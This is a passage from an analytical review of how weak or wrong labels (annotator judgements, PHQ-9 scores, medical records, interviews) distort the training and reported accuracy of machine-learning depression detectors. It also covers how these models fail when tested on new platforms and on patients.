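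With this safeguard, 85% of the days that Reece and colleagues' model flagged came from depressed participants, and it flagged 52% of those participants' days. But the researchers split the data randomly by day, so tweets from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The figures could therefore be too high for new users.

### Annotators and kappa

Annotators read a post and decide whether it shows depression or a particular symptom. To check their reliability, researchers give several annotators the same posts and compare the answers. The raw percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two people who each marked half the posts positive at random would still agree on half of them. Kappa corrects for this:

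kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Towards Preemptive Detection of Depression and Anxiety in Twitter* (Owen, Camacho-Collados and Espinosa-Anke, 2020), three annotators judged the same 150 tweets, all containing words related to depression or anxiety. On average, two annotators agreed on 80% of the tweets. The annotators judged about half the tweets positive, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

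Part of that agreement came from a rule for ambiguous tweets. After a first attempt, the annotators reported that they could not decide on some tweets, so Owen and colleagues told them to mark ambiguous ones positive, such as "Depression is not taken serious enough", which is an opinion about public attitudes. The finished dataset also has a positive label on a tweet whose writer hoped that a yellow phone case would cure their depression. The rule made sense for the researchers' purpose, because they expected medical experts to check every tweet the model picked out, so a missed case seemed worse than a false alarm. But a positive label means only that a tweet might come from someone with depression or anxiety, and a developer who reused the dataset for automatic screening would build the false alarms into the tool. Giving annotators a standard answer for the hardest tweets also tends to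 raise kappa without making the labels more accurate.

Agreement is lower when annotators have to name individual symptoms. Farruque and colleagues gave 1,500 tweets to four annotators, including a practising clinician and a person with a doctorate in psychiatry, with a detailed guideline based on the DSM and several rating scales. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was highest for suicidal thoughts (0.53) and changes in sleep (0.52). It was lower for the two core symptoms of depression, loss of interest (0.44) and low mood (0.43). It was lowest (0.38) for a catch-all label applied to tweets that suggested depression without one clear symptom.

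The same study also suggests that depressed people's accounts contain a lot of ordinary talk. Its 1,500 tweets came from users who had disclosed depression, and a group of models had already classified the tweets as depressive, but the final labels put 785 (52%) in the category "no evidence of depression". A dataset that gave every tweet its author's label would count all 785 as examples of depressive writing.

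Kappa measures how much annotators agree, and they can agree on the wrong answer. Milintsevich and colleagues examined posts from PRIMATE, a dataset of 2,003 posts in which five crowd workers had given each post a yes or no for each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The annotators' kappa was 0.67 at first and 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved, which would normally suggest reliable labels. The researchers trained several models on the dataset, which performed erratically on loss of interest or pleasure. One of the researchers, a practising clinical psychology intern, then relabelled that symptom in 170 posts.

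She separated posts that only mentioned the symptom from posts with clear evidence of it. For example, a post about having no drive to do anything mentions it, while a post about no longer enjoying hours of browsing videos gives clear evidence because it shows a loss. Her labels barely agreed with the original ones.

| Compared with the clinician's label | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Share of original positives she confirmed |
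|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom mentioned | 56% | 52% | 0.09 | 27% |
| Clear evidence of the symptom | 54% | 53% | 0.03 | 9% |

The published figures imply that the original annotators marked about 80 of the 170 posts positive. The clinician found a mention of the symptom in about 22 of those and clear evidence in about 7. She thought many of the others were closer to inner tension, a symptom on a different rating scale.

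This is strong evidence that the labels for this symptom are poor, but the size of the error is uncertain. The researchers chose posts on which a model had made at least one mistake, so these were probably harder than average. Only one clinician relabelled them, and loss of interest is difficult to define even for specialists, so a second clinician might have disagreed with her on many posts.

Using clinicians from the start should give better labels. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, had licensed professionals mark the symptoms in 1,017 posts and highlight the words that supported each one. But the average post was about 90 words long, too short for a clinician to tell whether the symptoms have lasted two weeks, whether they interfere with the writer's work, or whether the writer has ever had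 a manic episode. The label is therefore an expert description of a post. The posts were also unusual because the researchers had looked for signs of distress, and 56.5% expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

### Questionnaires and medical records

People at least report their own symptoms on a questionnaire, but their answers can still produce a false positive. Suppose Ines answers the PHQ-9 after two weeks that included night shifts. She reports poor sleep and tiredness nearly every day (3 points each), and changes in appetite and trouble concentrating on more than half the days (2 points each). Her total of 10 makes her a positive case, but a clinician would not diagnose major depressive disorder, because she has neither low mood nor loss of interest.

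In a review of whether stress at work causes depression, Mikkelsen and colleagues estimated how common such errors are, using the semistructured interview as the standard. In a general population where 5% of people have a depressive episode, they estimated that 60% to 90% of the positive cases identified by questionnaires or fully structured interviews would be false. They estimated that fewer than 3% of the negative labels would be wrong. The accuracy that Negeri and colleagues found for the PHQ-9 implies a similar error rate among positive labels. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them depressed, a sensitivity and specificity of 85% would produce about 43 correct positive labels and about 143 wrong ones, so 77% of the positive labels would be wrong.

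Most of the wrongly labelled people do have depressive symptoms, though not enough for a diagnosis. A model trained on these labels will therefore learn to detect general distress, and may do it well. Mikkelsen and colleagues calculated that if a workplace stressor was linked to milder symptoms but had no effect on depressive episodes, such labels could make it appear to raise the risk of depression by up to 50%. The same could happen to a feature in a screening model. Going out less, for example, might accompany ordinary unhappiness but appear to be a sign of the disorder.

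Labels taken from medical records are based on a doctor's judgement. Mikkelsen and colleagues estimate that 80% to 90% of depression diagnoses made in primary care are false positives, again assuming 5% prevalence. Reece and colleagues cite a review of 118 studies in which general practitioners, working without questionnaires, recognised about half of their depressed patients and correctly ruled out depression in 81% of the others. At 5% prevalence, those rates would make about 87% of the diagnoses wrong. The figure would be lower in practice, because people who visit a doctor are more likely to be depressed than people in general. Among the patients in the review, 22% were depressed and 58% of the diagnoses were wrong. Mikkelsen and colleagues estimate that about 25% of hospital diagnoses are false, but hospitals see only a small proportion of people with depression.

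Records also miss everyone who did not seek care. The Facebook study by Eichstaedt and colleagues used 569 emergency patients without a recorded depression diagnosis as its comparison group, whether or not a doctor had ever asked them about their mood. Prescriptions are an even weaker label for depression, since Mikkelsen and colleagues report that depressive symptoms are the reason for fewer than half of antidepressant prescriptions in primary care.

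### Diagnostic interviews

A semistructured interview avoids many of these errors because the clinician can ask Ines why she is sleeping badly and whether she still enjoys things. It provides the best label available, but two clinicians can still diagnose the same patient differently.

The American Psychiatric Association measured this disagreement in field trials before publishing DSM-5, the fifth edition of its manual, in 2013. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, four hours to two weeks apart, in their usual way, without a fixed script. Regier and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depressive disorder in adults, compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean the second clinician confirmed about half of the first one's diagnoses.

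The trials tested ordinary clinical interviews, often with patients who had several disorders. Clinicians should agree more when they use a semistructured interview, because they all cover the same questions. The trials' result therefore applies more directly to studies that label participants by "clinician diagnosis" without a structured interview. A model trained on one clinician's diagnoses would also learn some of that clinician's habits.

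Part of the difficulty is how depression is defined. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations. Two people with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. One may sleep too much, eat too much and move slowly, while the other is restless, sleepless and losing weight. Even if every interview label were correct, a model would have to learn to put these two people in the same class and a nurse who is tired but not depressed in the other.

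### Whether better labels make better models

Most datasets still rely on weak labels. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, put the share at about 75%, citing earlier publications. The share is higher in their own review of 67 social media studies published between 2022 and early 2025. Human annotation, including mood tags and forum labels, accounted for 76.5% of labels and users' own disclosures for 5.9%. Self-report scales supplied 10.3%, and clinicians' assessments or medical records 7.4%.

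Tang and colleagues also found that models trained on scales or clinical labels performed significantly worse than models trained on crowd tags, although the test statistic they report does not match its stated significance. An annotator's label depends entirely on the text of the post, so a model given the same text has everything it needs to reproduce the label. A clinical label also depends on things that the person never wrote down, so a lower score does not mean that a model is less useful. Consistent with this explanation, the average correlation with the labels was 0.75 for models that classified single posts, 0.53 for models that classified users and 0.25 for models that estimated a user's severity.

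In the same year, Shengming Zhang, Chaohai Zhang and Jiaxin Zhang, in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, pooled only models whose labels came from a clinical diagnosis or the PHQ-9. They rejected 253 full-text articles because the labels did not qualify, and excluded models developed only on public datasets. That left 15 models from 11 studies, with between 77 and 749 participants each. The pooled correlation, r, which they derived from each model's sensitivity and specificity, was 0.605. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to about 80% on both measures. Results varied so much that a new study's r could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85, equivalent to 56% to 95% on both measures. The pooled r is probably an overestimate, because the researchers took the best-performing model from each dataset.

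Models trained on clinicians' labels had a pooled r of 0.688, compared with 0.500 for models trained on PHQ-9 labels. These values are equivalent to about 85% and 74%, respectively, on both measures. Zhang and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (P = .03) in their results but call it not significant in their conclusions. They suggest that questionnaire scores may not match clinical diagnoses, which would limit the performance of models trained on those scores.

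The two groups of models also differ in other ways. Five of the eight models with clinicians' labels used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but only one of the seven with PHQ-9 labels did. Zhang and colleagues tested each difference separately, so their analysis cannot show which one matters. Their published sensitivities and specificities allow a rough check. The table shows the average of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

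| Type of model | Clinician's diagnosis | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler methods | 0.41 (3 models) | 0.39 (6 models) |
| Deep learning | 0.75 (5 models) | 0.69 (1 model) |
| All | 0.62 (8 models) | 0.43 (7 models) |

The gap nearly disappears among models of the same type, so most of it appears to come from the choice of method. The comparison includes few models and does not weight them by sample size, so it cannot rule out a real advantage for clinicians' labels.

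The two groups of models also analysed different kinds of text. Seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels analysed transcribed speech, a category made up largely of clinical interviews and psychological conversations. The eighth, by Geraci and colleagues, analysed notes in medical records, where a clinician may already have written down the symptoms behind the diagnosis. All seven models with PHQ-9 labels used written text such as social media posts, messages and essays. The higher figure therefore gives little indication of how a model would perform on digital traces, even if the labels are better.

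The clinical figure could also be higher because the groups differ more sharply. In four of the eight samples, exactly half the participants were depressed, which suggests that researchers recruited patients and a matching number of controls. Such samples tend to leave out people with intermediate symptoms, and Rykov and colleagues' wearable model reached 80% accuracy only when such people were excluded. A PHQ-9 cut-off, by contrast, divides a continuous range, so people who score 9 and 10 receive opposite labels although they may be almost equally unwell.

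Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between the share of depressed participants and performance, but that share does not measure how much the depressed and non-depressed groups differed in severity. A sample can be half depressed because researchers recruited severe cases and healthy volunteers, or because they split a group of mildly unhappy students in half. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of recruitment, researchers would have to give the same people both an interview and the PHQ-9, train the same model on the same posts once with each label, and test both versions against interviews with people who were not in the training data.

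## What wrong labels do to a model and to its reported accuracy

Developers use labels first to train a model and then to measure its accuracy, so wrong labels can damage both. The effect on measured accuracy depends on which people are mislabeled. Label errors unrelated to the model's score make the model look less accurate than it is, but if the model and the labels tend to be wrong about the same people, it looks more accurate than it is.

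### Random errors and the ceiling on the AUC

Suppose a developer tests a perfect detector of major depressive disorder on the 100 adults in the Canadian task force's table, using their PHQ-9 results as labels. The detector scores each of the 11 depressed adults above the other 89, so its true AUC is 1. But 13 of the 22 adults with a positive label are not depressed, and 2 of the 78 with a negative label are. To measure the AUC, the developer compares every labelled positive with every labelled negative, in 22 × 78 = 1,716 pairs.

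| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Pairs | Pairs the detector ranks as the labels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Not depressed | 9 × 76 = 684 | All 684 |
| Not depressed | Depressed | 13 × 2 = 26 | None |
| Depressed | Depressed | 9 × 2 = 18 | About half, 9 |
| Not depressed | Not depressed | 13 × 76 = 988 | About half, 494 |

The measured AUC is (684 + 9 + 494) / 1,716, or 0.69. Most of the loss comes from the 988 pairs in which neither person is depressed, because there is no real difference between them to detect.

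The same counting works for any model. Let *a* be the share of labelled positives who are not depressed and *b* the share of labelled negatives who are. The labels are right about both people in a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) of pairs, and the model ranks those pairs correctly as often as its true AUC. In a share *a* × *b* the labels are wrong about both people, so the model agrees with them only as often as 1 minus its true AUC. In all other pairs the two people have the same true condition, and the model agrees with the labels half the time. Adding these up and simplifying gives:

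measured AUC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true AUC + (*a* + *b*) / 2

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation differently, by averaging error rates over the possible cut-offs. The relation holds only if the wrongly labelled people are typical of their true group, so here the 13 non-depressed adults who screened positive would need to have the same distribution of model scores as the 76 who screened negative.

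For the PHQ-9 labels, *a* is 13/22 and *b* is 2/78, so a perfect detector scores 0.69. This ceiling rises with prevalence because there are fewer people without depression who could be wrongly labelled positive. The table uses the sensitivity (82%) and specificity (85%) from the 100-person example.

| Prevalence | *a* | *b* | Measured AUC of a perfect detector | Measured AUC of a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 |
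|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 11% | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Above about 50% the ceiling falls again, because more of the negative labels are wrong. The ceiling never exceeds 0.85 with the unrounded figures from Negeri and colleagues, which are 85% for both measures.

### What random errors do to the model itself

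Random label errors do less harm to training than to the reported AUC. As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, a higher true AUC always gives a higher measured one. The model that ranks people best on the flawed labels therefore also ranks them best on the correct labels, and the developer can find it without knowing *a* or *b*.

That result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, Menon and colleagues' upper bound on the gap between a model's AUC and the best possible AUC grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*), which is 2.6 for the labels in the 100-person table. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) also concludes that impure labels still affect learning when data are limited.

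Calibration does not survive random errors. A model trained on PHQ-9 labels learns the chance that someone will screen positive, and if the errors are random, that chance depends on the probability *p* that the person is depressed:

chance of a positive label = 0.82 × *p* + 0.15 × (1 − *p*)

Someone who is certainly not depressed gets a score of 0.15, and someone who certainly is gets 0.82. A developer who knows the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for *p* to convert every score back to a probability of depression.

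Ines's app shows 0.71, which the formula would convert to 0.84, although she does not have the disorder. Night shifts raised both her PHQ-9 total and her app score, so a test against PHQ-9 labels would count her as a correct detection. The formula does not apply to her because the label's error and the model's error have the same cause.

### Systematic errors

Label errors are systematic when the chance of a wrong label depends on a characteristic of the person, such as willingness to disclose a diagnosis or to seek care. If that characteristic also affects the digital trace, the model will learn it.

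A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are depressed. Its developer labels everyone who has announced a diagnosis as depressed. People who write a lot are more likely to have announced one.

| | Users | Depressed | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a lot | 350 | 50 | 20 |
| Write little | 650 | 50 | 2 |

Depression is about twice as common among users who write a lot as among those who write little (14% against 8%), but the depression label is 19 times as common (5.7% against 0.3%). A rule that flagged everyone who writes a lot would have an AUC of 0.79 when measured against the labels and 0.58 when measured against users' actual depression status. It would miss the half of depressed users who write little.

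Collecting more data would not help, because a larger sample averages out only errors that fall in both directions, and these nearly always favour heavy writers. With a million users in the same proportions, the developer would find the same AUC of 0.79, with a much narrower margin of error.

Labels from medical records can inflate accuracy in a similar way. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a reference test that detects only half of infected patients and has no false positives, used to evaluate a new test that detects 80 of 100 infected patients. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test will detect 40 of the 50 patients the reference found, and its measured sensitivity will be the correct 80%. If the tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test will detect 48 of the 50, and its measured sensitivity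 will be 96%. General practitioners also recognise only about half of their depressed patients. If the patients they recognise are those who talk openly about their mood, a model that works best on such patients will also appear more sensitive than it is.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated both random and correlated errors in the reference labels. When 10% of people have the condition, a test with 80% sensitivity appears to have only 50% sensitivity if 10% of the reference labels are randomly wrong. Strongly correlated errors make a test look better than it is. In an extreme case, Foody compared a test no more accurate than a coin toss with a reference that was wrong about 30% of people. If the test is also wrong about all of those people, it disagrees with the reference on only 20% of cases and appears 80% accurate.

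Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two tools. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference had limited effect on the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests, unless one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This could happen when a text model and a wristband model are compared on PHQ-9 labels. Messages and questionnaire answers both depend on how people describe themselves, while heart-rate readings do not, so the text model could score higher partly by repeating the questionnaire's mistakes.

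### Why published AUCs exceed the ceiling

*Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 10 studies of depression screening in adults and gives an AUC range of 0.85 to 0.95 for models that analyse text with transformers. The range comes from the only two of those studies that reported an AUC, both of which used PHQ labels. If the questionnaire's errors were random and as frequent as usual, even a perfect detector could not reach most of that range. Even at 30% prevalence, a measured AUC of 0.85 would imply a true AUC of 1.06, above the maximum of 1. Either the models share the questionnaire's errors, or the labels in these samples were unusually accurate.

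Shared errors are likely whenever the model's input resembles the questionnaire. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of this in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They gave 110 people at a university two interviews, one about their life history and one with ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression. Language models estimated each person's symptom count from one transcript or the other. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from the symptom interview correlated at 0.90 with the count from that interview, compared with 0.57 for its estimates from the life-history interview.

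The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the estimates with the participants' PHQ-9 scores, which came from neither transcript. The correlations were 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history. The 0.90 therefore mainly reflected the model's ability to read answers and count symptoms, as a second rater would. The sample was small. The life-history interview also included questions about sleep and eating, although leaving out the sleep symptom lowered the correlations by only about 0.04.

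Few digital traces overlap with their labels that completely, but many studies of "language-based" detection use interviews rather than ordinary messages. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues found that 73 of the 129 results they reviewed came from one family of datasets, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, which labels interviews with PHQ-8 scores. Across all their sources, accuracy was highest for structured clinical interviews (84%) and lowest for conversations between patients and therapists (70%, from only two studies). They suggest that direct questions about mood bring out clearer signs of depression. Such questions also bring the text closer to what the questionnaire asks.

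Alternatively, the samples may have contained few borderline people. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that, among the 44,503 people in the data that Negeri and colleagues pooled, the middle half of those with major depression scored between 9 and 18, and the middle half of those without it scored between 1 and 6. Many of the wrong labels therefore belong to people near the cut-off.

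If a researcher recruits only people who score 4 or less, or 15 or more, far fewer labels are wrong and the ceiling on AUC rises. Negeri and colleagues' figures for cut-offs of 5 and 15 imply that it rises from 0.81 to 0.92 in a population with 30% prevalence, and from 0.69 to 0.81 at 11%. An AUC of 0.90 could then be accurate in the 30% population, but it would describe only the 56% of people whose scores fell at the extremes.

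Both explanations can be true of the same study. The spread of questionnaire scores would show whether borderline people were missing. To find out whether the model shares the questionnaire's errors, researchers would need to interview people, particularly those like Ines whom both the model and the questionnaire flag.

### The claim that language models match the PHQ-9

Arias de la Torre and colleagues conclude that language-based models perform about as well as the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10. But nine of their 10 studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 to decide who was depressed, so those studies measured how well the models agree with a questionnaire. The PHQ-9's own accuracy figures come from comparisons with diagnostic interviews, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

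The size of the gap can be calculated for a hypothetical model that detects positive PHQ-9 results with 85% sensitivity and specificity. In the 100-person table, it would flag 85% of the 22 people who screened positive and 15% of the 78 who screened negative. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes about the questionnaire result are unrelated to whether the person is depressed.

| | PHQ-9 judged by interviews | Model judged by the PHQ-9 | Same model judged by interviews |
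|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 85% | 72% |
| Specificity | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 62% | 26% |

About 8 of this model's 30 flags would be correct, but a paper on it would report that it matches the PHQ-9, with 62% of its flags correct. A real model could do better if the traces held information about the disorder that the questionnaire misses, or worse if the model mainly detected general distress. The published comparisons cannot distinguish these cases.

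The review acknowledges that using a questionnaire as the reference could lead to "artificial estimations about the cases identified", and it calls for studies with diagnostic interviews. Its conclusion nevertheless repeats the claim of similar performance.

Only one of the 10 studies avoided PHQ labels. Its labels came from a clinician-rated depression scale and the MINI interview, and its model reached an AUC of 0.87 on Mandarin speech. That is encouraging, but a single study of speech cannot support a claim about language models in general. The highest AUC in the review, 0.99 for a model that combined speech and text, came from a study with PHQ-8 labels and no external test.

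It is also unclear how many of the models had an external test. The review's results section implies two, its discussion gives three and its table marks four. Two of those four studies used only interviews from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus and its extended version, so a stricter definition of "external" may explain part of the difference.

### Remedies and their limits

Adding annotators works well against random errors. If each of three annotators mislabels 20% of posts, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on about 10%. With five annotators, the majority will be wrong on about 6%. But annotators who read the same short post all lack the same information, and a majority vote cannot supply it. In the PRIMATE dataset, five annotators labeled each post for loss of interest, and a clinician later rejected most of those labels.

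*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, distinguishes a model's claim to find what experts see on X-rays from a claim to detect the disease itself. Labels that experts assign by looking at an X-ray are adequate for the first claim, but the second requires evidence from outside the image. Similarly, annotators' labels can support a claim that a model recognises posts that read as depressed, but not a claim that it recognises depressed people.

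Developers can also reduce the effect of wrong labels by changing the loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong score during training. The logistic loss, used in logistic regression, puts almost no limit on the penalty for a confident score that contradicts the label, so a few wrong labels can change the model substantially. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) studies losses that limit this effect. In a symmetric loss, the penalties for a score and its opposite always add up to the same constant. The paper proves that training for AUC with such a loss leads to the same best model whether the labels are clean or randomly corrupted. In its experiments with corrupted labels, symmetric losses did significantly better than many standard ones.

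However, a model trained with a symmetric loss can rank people but cannot provide a usable probability, so the app could not tell Ines that her chance was 0.71. The proof also assumes that the errors are random within each true group. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the harder case, in which the chance of a wrong label varies from person to person. No training method can correct the labels in the test set, so the reported accuracy would still be wrong.

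Some formulas correct the reported accuracy for wrong labels. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two that estimate a new test's sensitivity and specificity when those of the reference are known. Interview studies provide at least approximate values for the PHQ-9, but the values are usually unknown when the reference is forum membership or a matched phrase. Menon and colleagues note that, in general, the error rates cannot be estimated from the wrongly labelled data alone.

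In latent-class analysis, the analyst tries to do without a trusted reference by treating true depression as hidden and estimating it from several imperfect measures, such as a PHQ-9 result, a doctor's record and a model's flag. Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. If the measures' errors are unrelated, there are also seven unknowns to estimate: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities.

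Allowing for related errors adds two unknowns for each pair of measures, or six in all. Seven numbers cannot determine 13 unknowns, so analysts have to add assumptions. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a colorectal cancer example in which the analysts assumed that recorded cancer diagnoses are never false. That assumption would be unreasonable for recorded depression, since Mikkelsen and colleagues estimate that most primary care diagnoses are false positives. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* examines models that allow for related errors. But if the questionnaire, the record and the screening model all respond to general distress, the people the analysis classifies as depressed may simply be those who are distressed.

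Interviewing part of the sample provides information that none of these methods can. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 PHQ-9 results, 220 of them positive, and interviews everyone who screened positive and a random tenth of the rest, 78 people. Each person interviewed from the negative group then has to count as ten, a weighting that Negeri and colleagues applied to studies with this design. If the interviews find 90 depressed people among the 220 and 2 among the 78, the 2 represent 20, and the questionnaire's sensitivity is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Without weighting, it would appear to be 90 out of 92, or 98%.

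The researcher can use the same interviews to judge the model directly, without assuming anything about whether its errors resemble the questionnaire's. The main limit is the small number of missed cases. If the 78 had happened to include one depressed person instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 90%, and with three it would have been 75%. A precise estimate therefore requires many more interviews with people the questionnaire cleared, most of whom will be well.

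## Tests on patients, new platforms and different groups of people

Interviews can show how accurate a model is among the people interviewed, but those who later use the tool may be older, use a different platform or write in another dialect. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and external validation measures how much accuracy the model loses because of it. Most published figures come from an easier test, in which researchers shuffle a single dataset, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest.

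### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Randomly splitting the data can put the same person in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset holds ten two-week windows for each of 100 people, and each person has the same label in eight of the ten. A model that recognised people and repeated their usual label would be right 80% of the time. It couldn't do this for a new user, whose labels it has never seen.

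A simple model can often identify people from their phone and Fitbit records. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, released such data from 497 undergraduates at a US university, collected over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, which gave 705 person-years. The researchers trained a simple model to match each day's record to one of the 705 person-years. After training on 50 days from each, it was right 46% of the time, while a random guess would be right about once in 700 tries.

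The choice of comparison group can also make the task too easy. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, studied schizophrenia and matched control users to cases on language, number of posts, followers and accounts followed. They also removed every control who had mentioned schizophrenia. Relatives, students and people making jokes use the word on the real platform too, so a model that relied on it would do better in the test than in practice.

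Models can also learn quirks of a dataset. Xu and colleagues trained another simple model to identify which of the four years a day's record came from, and with data from 100 users it was right 91% of the time, against 25% by chance. When depression rates differ between years, recognising the year gives a screening model the same kind of advantage that enrolment site gave in the Garmin study.

Keeping each person's data in either the training set or the test set, as Emden and colleagues did, only prevents a model from recognising individuals. The test users still come from the same recruitment drive, period and platform as the training users, so the model's other advantages remain.

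### Models trained on Twitter and tested on patients

Ernala and colleagues tested models without those advantages. They trained three models on Twitter users labelled using common proxies for a diagnosis, and a fourth on patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in a clinical examination that included a structured interview. Schizophrenia is a psychotic disorder, so the exact figures may not apply to depression, but researchers use the same proxies to build depression datasets. All four models used counts of common words and phrases and LIWC categories. After cross-validation, the researchers tested each model on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy people, none of whom had been in the training data.

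| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | Cases and controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of an advocacy organisation's account | 861 and 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who stated that they had a diagnosis | 412 and 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose statements psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 and 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients | 68 and 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

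The model with the best result in cross-validation did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, well below chance, which means it gave the healthy person a higher score than the patient in four out of five pairs. It found only 2 of the 20 patients. In its training data, "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" had pointed to schizophrenia and swear words had pointed to the controls, so it had learned to recognise people who take an interest in mental health. As a result, it flagged a healthy person who had joked about being mentally ill and cleared a patient who swore a lot.

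Having psychiatrists check the statements helped, but the resulting model still did no better than chance. It flagged 15 of the 20 patients, but also 8 of the 9 healthy people. The model trained on patients flagged 14 of the patients and one healthy person.

A test on 29 people gives imprecise figures. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model and 0.28 to 0.74 for the model with checked statements. For the model trained on followers, the range is about 0.01 to 0.39, so its failure is very unlikely to be due to chance.

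The reason for the failure is less certain because the platform changed along with the labels. The three proxy models learned from tweets, but 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues defended the combination by comparing the average meaning of the words on the two sites, and found a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people, where 1 means identical. But the tweets with checked statements also had a similarity of 0.98 to the patients' posts, in a slightly different calculation, and the model trained on them still failed, so a high score does not rule out a platform effect.

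The mixture of platforms may also have helped the patient model. Only 15 of the 88 patients supplied Twitter data, compared with 23 of the 55 healthy participants, so a model that only distinguished Facebook from Twitter would have done better than chance. Most patients also had private accounts, whereas the proxy users posted publicly. The 0.82 was not externally validated, because the test patients came from the same recruitment effort as the training patients.

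A later study of depression, *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022), kept the platform constant. The researchers collected a year of tweets from 1,006 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire, and trained the same kind of classifier on them twice. The AUC was 0.83 when "depressed" meant that a person had used depression-related keywords in their tweets, but about 0.57 when it meant a high questionnaire score. Because the people and their tweets were identical, the labels account for the whole gap. People who used the keywords did have somewhat higher depression scores on average, but the keyword label, like an annotator's, came from the same text that the classifier used.

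### A change of platform mixed with a change of labels

Newer language models can also perform much worse on posts from outside the collection they were trained on. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four transformer models on 35,556 posts from a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, labelled "normal", "depression", "anxiety" or "stress". The average AUC across the four categories was 0.98 to 0.99 on other posts from the same collection. For the three models tested on independent data, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets.

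Both new test sets are collections of short texts that annotators had tagged with emotions, not depression, and Pall and Yadav renamed the tags. In the Reddit set, sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression", and anger became "stress". A comment expressing disappointment about a football result would therefore count as depression, and a model that reasonably classified it as normal would be marked wrong. Some of the fall must come from the new labels, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much.

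Pall and Yadav argue that the labels did not cause the fall, because it was about as large under four different ways of grouping the emotion tags. But all four groupings use the same tags, so none tests whether sadness is an adequate substitute for depression. Training the models further on a few hundred examples from each new platform raised the AUC by 0.22 on average, but those examples would teach a model both the platform's style and the new meaning of "depression". The fourth model had already trained on the emotion collection from which the Reddit test came, yet it reached only 0.70, which suggests that familiarity with the platform's language was not enough. However, its later training on the Kaggle posts may have overwritten some of what it had learned.

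The text itself also differed between platforms. The Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The models processed only the first 64 word fragments of each text, which cut off 59% of the Kaggle posts. For most categories, the ten words that most influenced a model on Kaggle were all different from the ten on Twitter. Pall and Yadav largely corrected the models' probabilities with a simple rescaling, but the AUC stayed almost unchanged.

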